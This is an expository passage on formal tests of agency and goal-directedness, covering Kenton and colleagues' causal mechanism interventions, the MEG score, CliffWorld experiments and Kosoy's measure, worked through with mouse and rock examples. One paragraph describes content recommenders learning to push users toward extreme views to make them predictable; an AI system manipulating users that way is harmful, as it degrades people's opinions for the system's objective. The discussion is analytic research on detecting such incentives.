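Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the test and present their own causal test as an improvement on both counts. One objection concerns very simple systems. If a system only ever makes one choice between two options, any policy it could have already has a description about as short as possible. A goal can't compress that description further, so the agent description can never be shorter than the device description.

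Suppose a system moves left or right, always in the same context, and has two possible goals that are opposite, one on each side. For any record of T moves, B of them to the left, the device likelihood is 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, B)), and the likelihood for either goal is the same. The agent and device descriptions therefore make the same predictions, as with the cheese-seeker that blunders and the device that misfires, and the posterior probability of an agent stays at 0.5 however long the observer watches.

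More varied observations help, up to a point. Suppose the mouse on the three squares steps toward the cheese in all ten trials, five with the cheese on the left and five with it on the right. The possible goals are to get the cheese and to avoid it. The agent likelihood is 1/11, as before. The device description must now fit each of the two contexts separately, with a likelihood of 1/6 for each and 1/36 overall. The posterior probability of an agent is 0.77, and after fifty trials on each side it would be 0.96. The agent description does better because one goal covers both situations, while the table of rules needs an entry for each. This advantage becomes enormous in Go, where the number of situations is astronomical.

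This answer relies on a device family in which the mouse's behavior when the cheese is on the left is unrelated to its behavior when the cheese is on the right. An observer might well include the single rule "step toward the side where you see cheese, with some rate of misfires", which predicts exactly what the agent mixture predicts. If that rule had half of the device family's prior, the posterior for an agent could never rise above two thirds, no matter what the mouse did or for how long. So Kenton and colleagues are right about systems that face only one situation, and for slightly richer systems the verdict depends heavily on which rules the observer considers.

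The limiting case is a system that can do only one thing. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine replacing the mouse with a "cheese-craving stone". The stone cannot move, so its random and optimal behaviour are the same, and what it does is no evidence for or against its having a goal.

### The rock in the pipe

The other objection is about a system that does the right thing by accident. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the goal is to reduce the flow of water, the rock's behaviour is optimal. Because the test is based only on what a system does, it could classify the rock as an agent.

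Suppose an observer allows the rock four moves, staying put or rolling in any of three directions. Suppose also that there are four possible goals, and that staying put is the best move for only one of them, stopping the water. A rock that stays put is then the same case as the system that kept moving right. The probability that it is an agent is 0.87 after ten steps and 0.998 after a hundred. Longer observation makes the mistake worse, because every further step on which the rock does nothing counts as another good decision.

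Oesterheld's question of how many other things would have served the goal equally well doesn't help either. Very few objects would fit the pipe as neatly as the rock does, so on his account the fit is evidence for the goal. He treats "this structure has the goal" as equivalent to "someone with this goal chose this structure". It is reasonable to wonder whether a plumber put the rock there, but the answer wouldn't show that the rock itself is trying to do anything.

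Varied observation works much better here. Suppose that after ten steps the pipe widens, so that the rock would have to roll to one side to keep the water back, but it stays where it is. If the device rules treat the wider pipe as a new context, this one failure to respond lowers the probability of an agent from 0.87 to about 0.42. After ten such failures, the odds in favour of a device are more than a million to one. The method of Orseau and colleagues allows an observer to use a record like this, so the objection applies only to records from surroundings that never change in a way that matters to the supposed goal.

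But an observer who can only watch has to wait for the pipe to widen, which may never happen. Other tests that rely on ordinary behaviour have the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a spurious goal can predict a system's actions well under one set of conditions, perhaps because it is correlated with the real goal there, and suggest that interventions might distinguish the two goals.

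If the pipe widens and the rock still doesn't move, it might want to stop the water but not have noticed the change. This kind of explanation is a real problem for systems that might have beliefs, even if it sounds silly for a rock. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains that many combinations of a goal and a picture of the world fit the same behaviour, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly shows a highway as its destination. Orseau and colleagues worked out the best moves in their maze experiments from the true map, so a triangle heading sensibly for where it mistakenly believed the balloon to be would have looked either incompetent or like a device. Their general framework allows for agents that are uncertain about their environment and learn as they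 go, but the observer then has to make assumptions about what the agent believes.

Kenton and colleagues propose to deal with both difficulties experimentally, by widening the pipe and giving the system every opportunity to find out that it is wider.

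## Testing whether behaviour would change if its consequences changed

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition builds on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit, so it would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe, by contrast, would stay as it is if the pipe widened.

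Because the definition is about what a system would do, an observer usually has to change the consequences of its actions and see whether its behaviour changes. This is more work than watching, but it works even on very simple systems. If a mouse can only step left or right, its behaviour is too simple for attributing a goal to shorten the description, but the mouse can still step differently when the floor changes.

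### The mouse on the ice

In the example that Kenton and colleagues use, the mouse stands in the middle of the three squares and cannot see the cheese before it moves. The floor is icy, as before, so the mouse lands on the side it steps toward only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that steps right can therefore get the cheese in two ways, by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

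P(cheese | step right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | step left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants the cheese should step right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap, and the mouse will start stepping left once it learns of the change. Changing the ice so that p is 0.25 has the same effect.

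A weaker change can fail to reveal an agent. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, stepping right still finds the cheese with probability 0.55, against 0.45 for stepping left, so a mouse seeking the cheese would keep stepping right, as would a mouse with a fixed habit of doing so. The advantage of stepping right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the best step changes only when this product changes sign. A change in q from 0.51 to 0.49 would therefore be a better experiment in principle than a change from 0.9 to 0.6, but a mouse would need tens of thousands of trials to notice it. So a system's failure to respond is evidence against agency only if the experimenter has made a different action clearly better, and judging which action is better requires guessing the system's goal.

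### Changing the rules

To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in a causal model into *object-level variables* and *mechanism variables*. The object-level variables here are the mouse's step, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has its own mechanism variable, which is the mouse's policy for the step, the iciness p for the position, and the cheese's distribution q for whether the mouse gets the cheese.

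Pushing the mouse changes only an object-level variable, while changing the ice changes a rule, and the mouse may change its own rule in response. Game theorists need the same distinction when they ask how players would respond to a change. Hammond, Fox and colleagues, whose *mechanised* causal games supply much of the formalism, treat it systematically in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). They distinguish pre-policy interventions, made before the players choose their policies, from post-policy interventions, made too late for the players to take into account.

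The test needs pre-policy interventions that the system can find out about. We can simply tell people about them. For a mouse, Kenton and colleagues suggest repeated trials. A change to a rule applies in every trial, so the mouse can learn about it from earlier ones. The experimenter then works out the new policy from a large number of trials (strictly speaking, an infinite number) after the mouse has stopped learning. A change to an object-level variable happens in a single trial after that point, and the mouse can't adapt to it because, by assumption, it can learn only between trials.

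This makes a negative result hard to interpret, because a mouse that doesn't care about the cheese and a mouse that hasn't noticed the change will both carry on as before. Having several agents complicates things further, since a firm may know that its customers have changed while its rival does not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the formalism to these cases by letting each agent choose its policy based only on the interventions it can see.

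### From experiments to a causal graph

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm draws a graph from the results of all these experiments. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, varies the first, and checks whether the second changes. The algorithm adds the arrow if the second variable changes under any setting of the others.

The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanism variables, so there are 30 possible arrows between them. Seven are real. The mouse's step affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Each of the three mechanism variables affects its own object-level variable. The other two arrows run from the iciness and the cheese's distribution to the mouse's policy, because the policy changes when either of them does. No arrows run the other way, since the ice doesn't change when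 the mouse adopts a new policy.

Researchers who use causal models commonly assume that there are no arrows between mechanism variables, meaning that each rule stays the same when another changes. The way temperature depends on altitude, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues argue that this assumption fails wherever there are agents, and they use its failure to find them. Their algorithm finds no agents in a system where one variable affects a second, which affects a third, and no rule changes when another does.

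The procedure takes a lot of computation. For each pair of variables, the algorithm as written may have to go through every combination of settings of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the discussion under the post in which Kenton and colleagues presented the work, Kenton gave a lower estimate, that the computation grows with the square of the number of variables, which is how the number of pairs grows. He suggested merging variables if the algorithm needed too much computation. He expected that this would not usually change whether the algorithm found any agents, though it could change how many it found.

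### Finding out what the mouse wants

The graph so far shows that the mouse responds to the ice and to the cheese's distribution. It doesn't show whether the mouse cares about where it lands or only about eating. To find out, the experimenter cuts the link between the two, for instance by giving the mouse cheese half the time wherever it lands. Kenton and colleagues call this a *structural mechanism intervention*, which means a change to a variable's rule that makes the variable ignore its direct causes:

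P(variable | direct causes, do(new rule)) = P(variable | do(new rule))

An experimenter can also cut the link between the mouse's step and its position, by making the floor so slippery that p is 0.5.

The table compares three mice. One wants cheese, one likes being on the right-hand square for its own sake, and one steps right whatever happens. The table shows which step each mouse would settle on after enough trials, assuming all three step right when neither side is better.

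| Floor | Cheese | Wants cheese | Likes the right-hand square | Always steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75 | Usually on the right | Right | Right | Right |
| p = 0.75 | Usually on the left | Left | Right | Right |
| p = 0.25 | Usually on the right | Left | Left | Right |
| p = 0.75 | Half the time, wherever the mouse lands | Right | Right | Right |
| p = 0.25 | Half the time, wherever the mouse lands | Right | Left | Right |
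| p = 0.5 | On either side | Right | Right | Right |

When getting the cheese depends on a mouse's position, the first two mice both respond to a change in the ice. After the experimenter cuts that link, only the mouse that likes the right-hand square still responds, because the other mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues record this difference by marking some of the arrows between mechanism variables as *terminal*. An arrow from the rule for an outcome to the rule for an action is terminal if it meets two conditions. First, the action's rule must still respond to the outcome's rule after the experimenter cuts the outcome off from everything it directly affects, which shows that the outcome matters for its own sake. Second, the response must disappear when the experimenter cuts the action off from everything it directly affects, which shows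 that the action was changing because of its consequences.

For the cheese-seeking mouse, the arrow from the cheese's distribution to the policy is terminal. The first condition holds automatically because getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model. The second holds because the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is at p = 0.5. The arrow from the iciness to the policy fails the first condition.

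The second condition excludes cases where the policy changes for reasons unrelated to what the action achieves. Suppose that icier floors chill the mouse's feet, and that cold feet make it veer left. Its policy then depends on the ice, and would still do so even if the mouse's step had no effect on where it landed.

The second algorithm turns the marked graph into a description of agents. For every terminal arrow, it labels the action a *decision* and the outcome a *utility*, and it labels all remaining variables *chance* variables. Decisions and utilities joined by a chain of terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the cheese-seeking mouse, this gives one agent, whose decision is its step and whose utility is getting the cheese. For the mouse that likes the right-hand square, the utility is its position. The mouse that always steps right gets no decisions or utilities, so it is not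 an agent.

The graph can be informative even when nobody doubts that an agent is present. Systems that recommend content may learn to push people toward more extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to prevent this by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the causal graph of ordinary variables, such a system appears to have no incentive to change anyone's mind. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the model of the user was built. If the developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and so the system's policy. The system would be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which by the causal definition is a sign that it is trying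 to influence them. A model built differently might not have this problem, but the graph distinguishes the two cases only if it includes the mechanism variables.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct description, with every decision, utility and chance variable properly labelled and every agent distinguished from the others. The theorem depends on five assumptions:

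1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one linked group, in which decisions affect the agent's own utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent responds in the best possible way, given what the others do.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have rules that respond to other rules in the way that terminal arrows record.
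5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way at all.

The proof uses the last assumption to set up an ideal experiment. If a decision affects a utility through a chain of other variables, the experimenter can make each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so that the utility is 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. The agent then chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent chooses 0. When the experimenter disconnects the decision from its effects, every policy is equally good, so the agent stays with its favourite and no longer responds to the reversal. The third assumption matters here because an agent that wavered between equally good policies would seem to be responding to something.

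The assumptions are strong. Real animals and people don't always find the best response, and no laboratory can make a person react to anything in any way the experimenter chooses. The algorithms never mistake a chance variable for a decision because the fourth assumption rules out chance variables that would cause the mistake. The theorem therefore shows that experiments can identify the agents in a system if it already consists of ideal agents and unresponsive mechanisms. It doesn't show that whatever passes the test is an agent. That claim depends on the argument that acting for reasons and adapting to consequences are the same thing.

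Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the algorithms will find a decision but may also report decisions that aren't there. The model has to include the agent's utility, or a variable on the causal path to it, and this has to matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter has to be able to change which policy is best, in a way that the agent can respond to. An experiment on a real animal would probably have to rely on these weaker conditions.

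### A merged pair and a missing agent

The first assumption excludes some ordinary situations, and Kenton and colleagues describe two in which the algorithms go wrong.

In one example, a robot helps a human who knows her own preferences, which the robot must infer from her actions. Each makes two decisions, and they share a utility that depends on all four decisions and on her preferences. The first algorithm draws the right arrows. The second then assigns all four decisions to a single agent, because terminal arrows connect them to one utility. Treating a pair who cooperate perfectly as one agent makes some sense, but it hides the robot's lack of information that the human has. Kenton and colleagues suspect that one could separate the two by looking at how their policies depend on each other, but leave this for later work.

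In the other, an agent's action affects its own utility only through somebody else's policy. Suppose a warehouse owner decides each day whether to inspect a worker, who is fined if caught being careless. The owner cares only about breakages, and inspections cost nothing. An inspection on a given day doesn't prevent breakages, because the worker has already chosen how careful to be without knowing whether the owner will come. But a policy of frequent inspections does, because the worker learns about it and takes more care.

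Inspections benefit the owner only by changing the worker's policy, but the first algorithm holds that policy fixed while it tests whether the owner's policy responds to anything. The owner then has no reason to respond, so the second algorithm labels the inspections a chance variable. Anyone who makes threats or promises, or tries to build a reputation, may also benefit from their policy through its effect on other agents' policies. The second assumption excludes agents who exploit this effect, because it requires each agent to choose the best response to the others' policies, taken as fixed. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real systems learn to exploit it.

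### Including the process that made the system

Many systems that don't adapt were produced by a process that does. A spinal reflex pulls your hand away from a hot stove, and it will do so even if an experimenter arranges for pulling away to hurt more, so the reflex alone fails the test. But if pulling away had usually been harmful, humans would presumably have evolved a different reflex, so the reflex and the evolutionary process that produced it pass the test together.

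Kenton and colleagues accept both verdicts. Whether the test finds an agent may depend on whether the observer includes the process that created the system, such as a thermostat's designers or a network's training. They consider this an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. In the discussion under the post, Everitt, one of the authors, wrote that such systems inherit their agency. He contrasted them with "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

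The system must have a chance to adapt, so the experimenter has to decide how long to wait and what may change in the meantime. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of cold weather in *Agency from a causal perspective*. A person who feels cold can fetch a coat at once, but a species takes many generations to evolve thicker fur. An experimenter who waits an hour will see only the first adaptation.

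Including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. If people's legs were longer, furniture makers would build higher chairs, so a chair and its maker together count as an agent. That is fine as long as we apply the verdict only to the pair. It gives us no reason to expect the chair alone to respond if it loses a leg.

### What counts as a mechanism

Someone has to specify which variables are mechanisms before the test starts. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define the term and that the choice determines the outcome. MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, so this is partly self-criticism.

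Their example is the mouse that sees where the cheese is and steps toward it. The ordinary causal model of this mouse has no variables labelled as mechanisms, so the algorithms find no agent. But the cheese's location determines which step gets the cheese, so it could equally well be labelled as the rule that governs eating. The mouse's response to what it sees then counts as a change of policy in response to a change in a rule, and the algorithms find an agent, even though the mouse and the cheese are the same as before.

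Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on causal models of incentives, had raised a similar problem in the 2022 discussion under the post. Physical systems aren't already divided into mechanisms and ordinary variables. To apply the test to an ant that fights for its nest, we would have to decide what its policy is and whether anything inside the ant represents how fighting affects its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to explain how to identify them.

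Everitt replied that repeated trials provide a natural division, and that the paper should have emphasized this more. Its example is a gambler, or a program, that repeatedly chooses an arm of a slot machine and receives a payout. In the second round, the player's policy may depend on which arm it pulled in the first and what that arm paid. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the model, the influence that passed through them becomes a direct arrow from the machine's payout rule to the player's policy. Merging the two rounds' copies of each rule gives a graph with one choice, one payout and a rule for each. The algorithms then label the choice a decision and the payout a utility. The mechanisms are whatever stays the same from one round to the next unless something changes it, so nobody had to stipulate which variables they were.

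This reply works well when the situation clearly divides into rounds. It also handles the example of the mouse that sees the cheese, if the cheese moves at random from trial to trial. The cheese's position is then an ordinary variable, and the mouse's habit of stepping toward it is a policy, which may or may not change when the experimenter alters the ice.

The observer still has to decide what counts as a round. Suppose the cheese stays in one place all day and the mouse makes twenty trips, finding the cheese on the third and going straight to it on the remaining seventeen. If each trip is a round, the mouse has changed its policy in response to where the cheese was. If each day is a round, the mouse may be following a single policy, "search, then keep going back to where the food was", which may never change however often the experimenter moves the cheese overnight. The repeated-trials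 reading replaces an arbitrary label with a choice of timescale. This is an improvement because we can at least say what we are choosing and why, but the verdict still depends on the choice. The reading also can't be applied to a system that acts only once, because there are no repeated rounds to compare.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the algorithms are for. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a summary for general readers by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), describes them as an experimental process that can help assess whether a system contains an agent. MacDermott and colleagues regard them as theoretical and impossible to apply in practice. Everitt himself wrote in the discussion that the main value of the work was conceptual, and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms existed.

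### Goals that are not variables

MacDermott and colleagues also object to how the test handles goals. Its algorithms can identify a utility only among the variables the modeller has included. On Dennett's view, a goal is something we ascribe to a system to predict it, so it seems odd to treat it as a thing in the world, like the ice or the cheese.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) object for a different reason to making each agent's utility a separate variable. A causal model has to allow an experimenter to change each variable independently, but utilities can be logically related. If one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible, fixing one agent's utility fixes the other's. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore leave utilities out of the graph and define each one as a function of the ordinary variables,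 here the number of bicycles.

They define agency relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, such as always choosing the best response. A variable's rule is an agent, relative to both, if it responds to every possible setting of the other rules as that standard requires. They point out an awkward consequence of this definition. A rock counts as an agent if its utility function assigns the same value to everything, because whatever it does is then a best response. Describing the rock this way can't produce a false prediction, since the description is compatible with anything the rock does.

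To exclude cases like the rock, Jørgensen and colleagues add that a *non-trivial* agent must behave differently under at least two settings of the other rules. This isn't quite enough. The mouse that veers left when its feet are cold still counts as a non-trivial agent relative to a constant utility function, because it behaves differently on different floors and, if it is indifferent to everything, veering left is as good a response as any. The second condition on terminal arrows, which checks whether the response disappears when the action has no effects, would have excluded the mouse.

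### Adaptation and knowledge

The causal test requires a system to respond when the consequences of its actions change, but doesn't specify how. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM, 2025) proposes a stricter requirement. It adopts the causal definition under the name "functional agency" and splits it into three conditions. The system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes in a way that maintains or improves its performance. One of its examples is a robotic gripper that changes its grasp when one of its fingers stops responding properly to commands.

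The last condition is sensible, since a system whose changes in behaviour were always for the worse would hardly be pursuing the objective. The requirement of an internal representation is more contentious. Miehling and colleagues judge whether a system meets it from general knowledge of how such systems work, not from experiments. A behavioural test was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

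The two may differ less than they seem to. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent responds well enough to a wide range of interventions, a causal model of its environment can be reconstructed from its responses. They do this by mixing two interventions in varying proportions and finding the point at which the agent switches actions.

In a simple version, an observer can see what the mouse on the ice does but doesn't know q, the probability that the cheese is on the right. The observer leaves the cheese alone in a fraction m of trials and puts it on the left in the rest. The cheese is then on the right with probability mq, and a mouse that wants it will switch from stepping right to stepping left when mq falls below 0.5. The observer can therefore work out q without looking at the cheese, by lowering m gradually, giving the mouse time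 to learn at each stage, and noting when it switches. If the mouse switches at m = 0.556, q is 0.5 / 0.556, or about 0.9.

This works only because the mouse switches at exactly the right point. We learn nothing from a mouse that always steps right, and we get a wrong estimate from one that switches late. So a system can pass the causal test in one or two experiments without knowing much about its surroundings, but one that keeps passing across many different changes must have learned, in some form, how its actions lead to their effects.

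## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett, but they focus on how much a goal helps us predict behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives different scores to a mouse that goes for the cheese eight times out of ten and one that never misses. Both mice can pass the causal test, which gives only a yes or a no.

### From a goal to a prediction

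To predict a mouse that makes mistakes, we need to know its goal and also have a model of how often it errs and which mistakes are likely. Orseau and colleagues used a single error rate. MacDermott and colleagues instead use the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution that meets our requirements. Entropy here is the average of −log P(action), and is highest when all actions are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a justification from game theory. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that meet the requirements, choosing the most random one minimises our expected log loss.

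The requirement in MEG is a level of success. For every average utility that some policy can reach, we take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a family of model policies, which runs from perfect failure through random choice to perfect success. We then find the member that best predicts the observed policy and subtract the score of uniform guessing:

MEG = max over model policies of E[sum over decisions of (log P_model(action | what the actor sees) − log(1 / number of actions))]

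The expectation E is over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. An observer who has only records of the system's behaviour can average over those records instead.

Suppose the mouse on the three squares sees the cheese and steps toward it with probability 0.8. Reaching the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. For a single decision, the model policies make each action's probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), as in the inverse planning models. Setting β = ln 2 gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 for stepping toward the cheese, which matches the mouse exactly. As before, the log-likelihood per step is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. If the mouse always steps toward the cheese, the model's predictions become perfect as β goes to infinity, and the score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69. Scores rise slowly at first, from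 only 0.02 for a mouse that steps toward the cheese 60% of the time to 0.37 for one that does so 90% of the time.

### Longer tasks and unknown goals

When a task has several steps, the value of an action depends on what the actor will do afterwards. The model policies use a "soft" value, calculated backwards from the last decision:

Q(action now) = E[utility now + (1/β) × log(sum over next actions of exp(β × Q(next action)))]

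At very high β, the log term is the value of the best next action. At lower β, the other options count too. Suppose the mouse chooses between two rooms with two exits each. In the first room, both exits lead to cheese worth 1, but in the second, only one does. A perfect planner would be indifferent between the rooms. A soft-optimal mouse with β = 1 enters the first room with probability 0.59, because there it gets the cheese whichever exit it picks.

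To find the score, the algorithm starts with some β, calculates the soft-optimal policy and compares its average utility with that of the observed policy. It raises β if the observed policy's average is higher and lowers β if it is lower. The 80% mouse has an average utility of 0.6. If β starts at zero and changes by the full difference each time, its next values are 0.6, 0.66, 0.68 and so on, approaching ln 2, or about 0.69. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

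The search ends when the model policy does exactly as well at the goal as the observed one. So in a Markov decision process, the score for a known goal is the entropy of uniform guessing minus the entropy of the most random policy that does equally well. For the 80% mouse, this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The score therefore depends only on how well the observed policy achieves the goal, not on its method.

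Often we don't know what the goal might be. For example, we may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. With a single piece of cheese, there are only three cases to consider: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or doesn't care. For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights together with β. This search can stop short of the maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

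### Properties of the score

Multiplying a utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we fixed β at 1, doubling both the value of the cheese from 1 to 2 and the penalty for missing it would raise the log-probability of a correct step from −0.13 to −0.018, so the same mouse would look more goal-directed. In MEG, the best β halves when the utilities double, so the prediction stays the same.

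The multiplier may be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) is negative for such policies.

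MEG ranges from zero to the sum of log(number of actions) over all decisions. Each choice between two actions adds 0.69 to the maximum, and each choice among four adds 1.39. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so a score of 20 in a long task may indicate a clumsier agent than a score of 10 in a short one.

A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, because all policies then do equally well and random choice is the only model policy. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese in the maze, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. They are right, and we should read a zero as a lack of evidence. They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it steps, and wonder whether the result still holds, since the mouse does affect where it goes. It does, because the proof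 requires only that every policy has the same average utility.

The remaining result is about variables that lie between an action and a later outcome. On the icy floor, the mouse cannot see the cheese before it moves, and its step affects whether it eats only through where it lands. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the score for the intermediate variable, with the best choice of utility function, is at least as high as the score for the final outcome. If each square's utility equals the chance of finding cheese there, 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left, then every policy has the same average utility as it has under the goal about cheese. Any prediction that follows from a goal about cheese therefore also follows from a goal about squares.

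One consequence is that we needn't wait for distant outcomes. An agent directed at next week's results scores at least as high for tomorrow's, provided tomorrow's variables include everything through which its actions affect next week. Without that condition, the earlier variables can score lower. If the cheese is equally often on either side and the mouse can see it, the 80% mouse scores 0.19 for cheese but zero for its position alone, because it wants to be on different squares at different times. Another consequence is that MEG can't distinguish the mouse that wants cheese from the one that likes the right-hand square, whereas the causal test could do so by cutting the link between the cheese and the square.

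### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent up one extra square. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

One experiment widened the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each version. The unknown-goal scores are averages over several runs, because the neural network starts from random weights.

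| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the actual reward falls by about half, although each policy is optimal for its task. More policies do well when the goal is wider, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The other score stays high and hardly changes, because the search can choose a different goal from the one the policy was optimal for. The optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest part of the goal, and the search finds a narrower goal, containing only those squares, that predicts this better.

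Two of the numbers don't fit this account. The score for the actual reward rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal grows to four squares, which can't be chance variation between runs because calculating that score involves no randomness. The paper doesn't explain the rise. Perhaps the fourth square left fewer ties between equally good moves, which would make the best policy more predictable. With the one-square goal, the best goal should score at least as high as the actual reward if the network can represent that reward, but its average is 3.5 nats lower, presumably because the search got stuck.

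In the other experiment, the agent acted optimally except that it chose at random a given fraction of the time.

| Random actions | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the actual reward | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Score for the best goal found | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |

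Both scores fall toward zero, as they should, since nearly random behaviour doesn't suit any goal. The paper doesn't explain the surprising gap at 10%. A likely cause is that soft-optimal policies make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, while this agent slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

Suppose a mouse makes two choices and gets each wrong one time in ten, but one mistake loses 1 unit of reward and the other loses 10. The best single value of β is about 0.26, which predicts errors 43% of the time on the first choice and 7% on the second. The mouse scores 0.46 nats for this goal, but it would score 0.74 for an invented goal that makes both mistakes equally bad. A search over unknown goals can find such a goal. It is hard to say whether this explains all of a tenfold gap, but a low score for a known goal can reflect an unusual pattern of mistakes as well as a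 lack of interest in the goal.

### Where the score applies and what it costs

MEG scores a policy only on the situations the policy leads to. A mouse that moves skilfully in the left half of a maze and wanders aimlessly in the right half gets a high score if its first step is to the left. If we change only that step, the score drops to nearly zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost identical policies can get such different scores, which is another reason to measure MEG under interventions as well.

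They also expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments. The algorithm has to recalculate the soft values every time it changes β. The CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a second agent makes the problem much harder. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and one sees the other moving away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing, or it may just be bad at following a scent. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious difficulty if both mice keep adapting to each other. If one mouse's policy is fixed, however, we can treat that mouse as part of the environment. A successful bluff would then count towards the other mouse's MEG score, because moving away helps it get the cheese.

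### A stronger rival than random choice

MEG compares a goal with random choice, but not with a mechanical rule. If the observer treats the rock that blocks a pipe as having four possible moves, the rock gets the maximum score of 1.39 nats per step for the goal of stopping the water, even though the rule "stays put" predicts its behaviour just as well.

A measure that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, deals with this. One version of it is

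score = log(1 / P(a random policy does at least as well)) − K(goal, beliefs)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies both the goal and the system's prior beliefs about its environment. The logarithm is to base 2, and the score is the highest value for any goal and beliefs. The first term measures how rare it is to do so well. MEG is already close to a measure of rarity: a coin-flipping mouse would get the cheese at least 80 times in 100 with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is 21, while a hundred trials at 0.19 nats each make 19.

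The difference is what counts as a random policy. In Kosoy's measure, short programs are more probable than long ones. The rock's policy, "always stay put", is a very short program, so a random program has a fair chance of doing the same, and the rock scores about zero. If all sequences of moves were equally probable, staying put for 100 steps would have a probability of 4⁻¹⁰⁰, and the rock would score 200 bits, minus the few bits needed to describe that goal.

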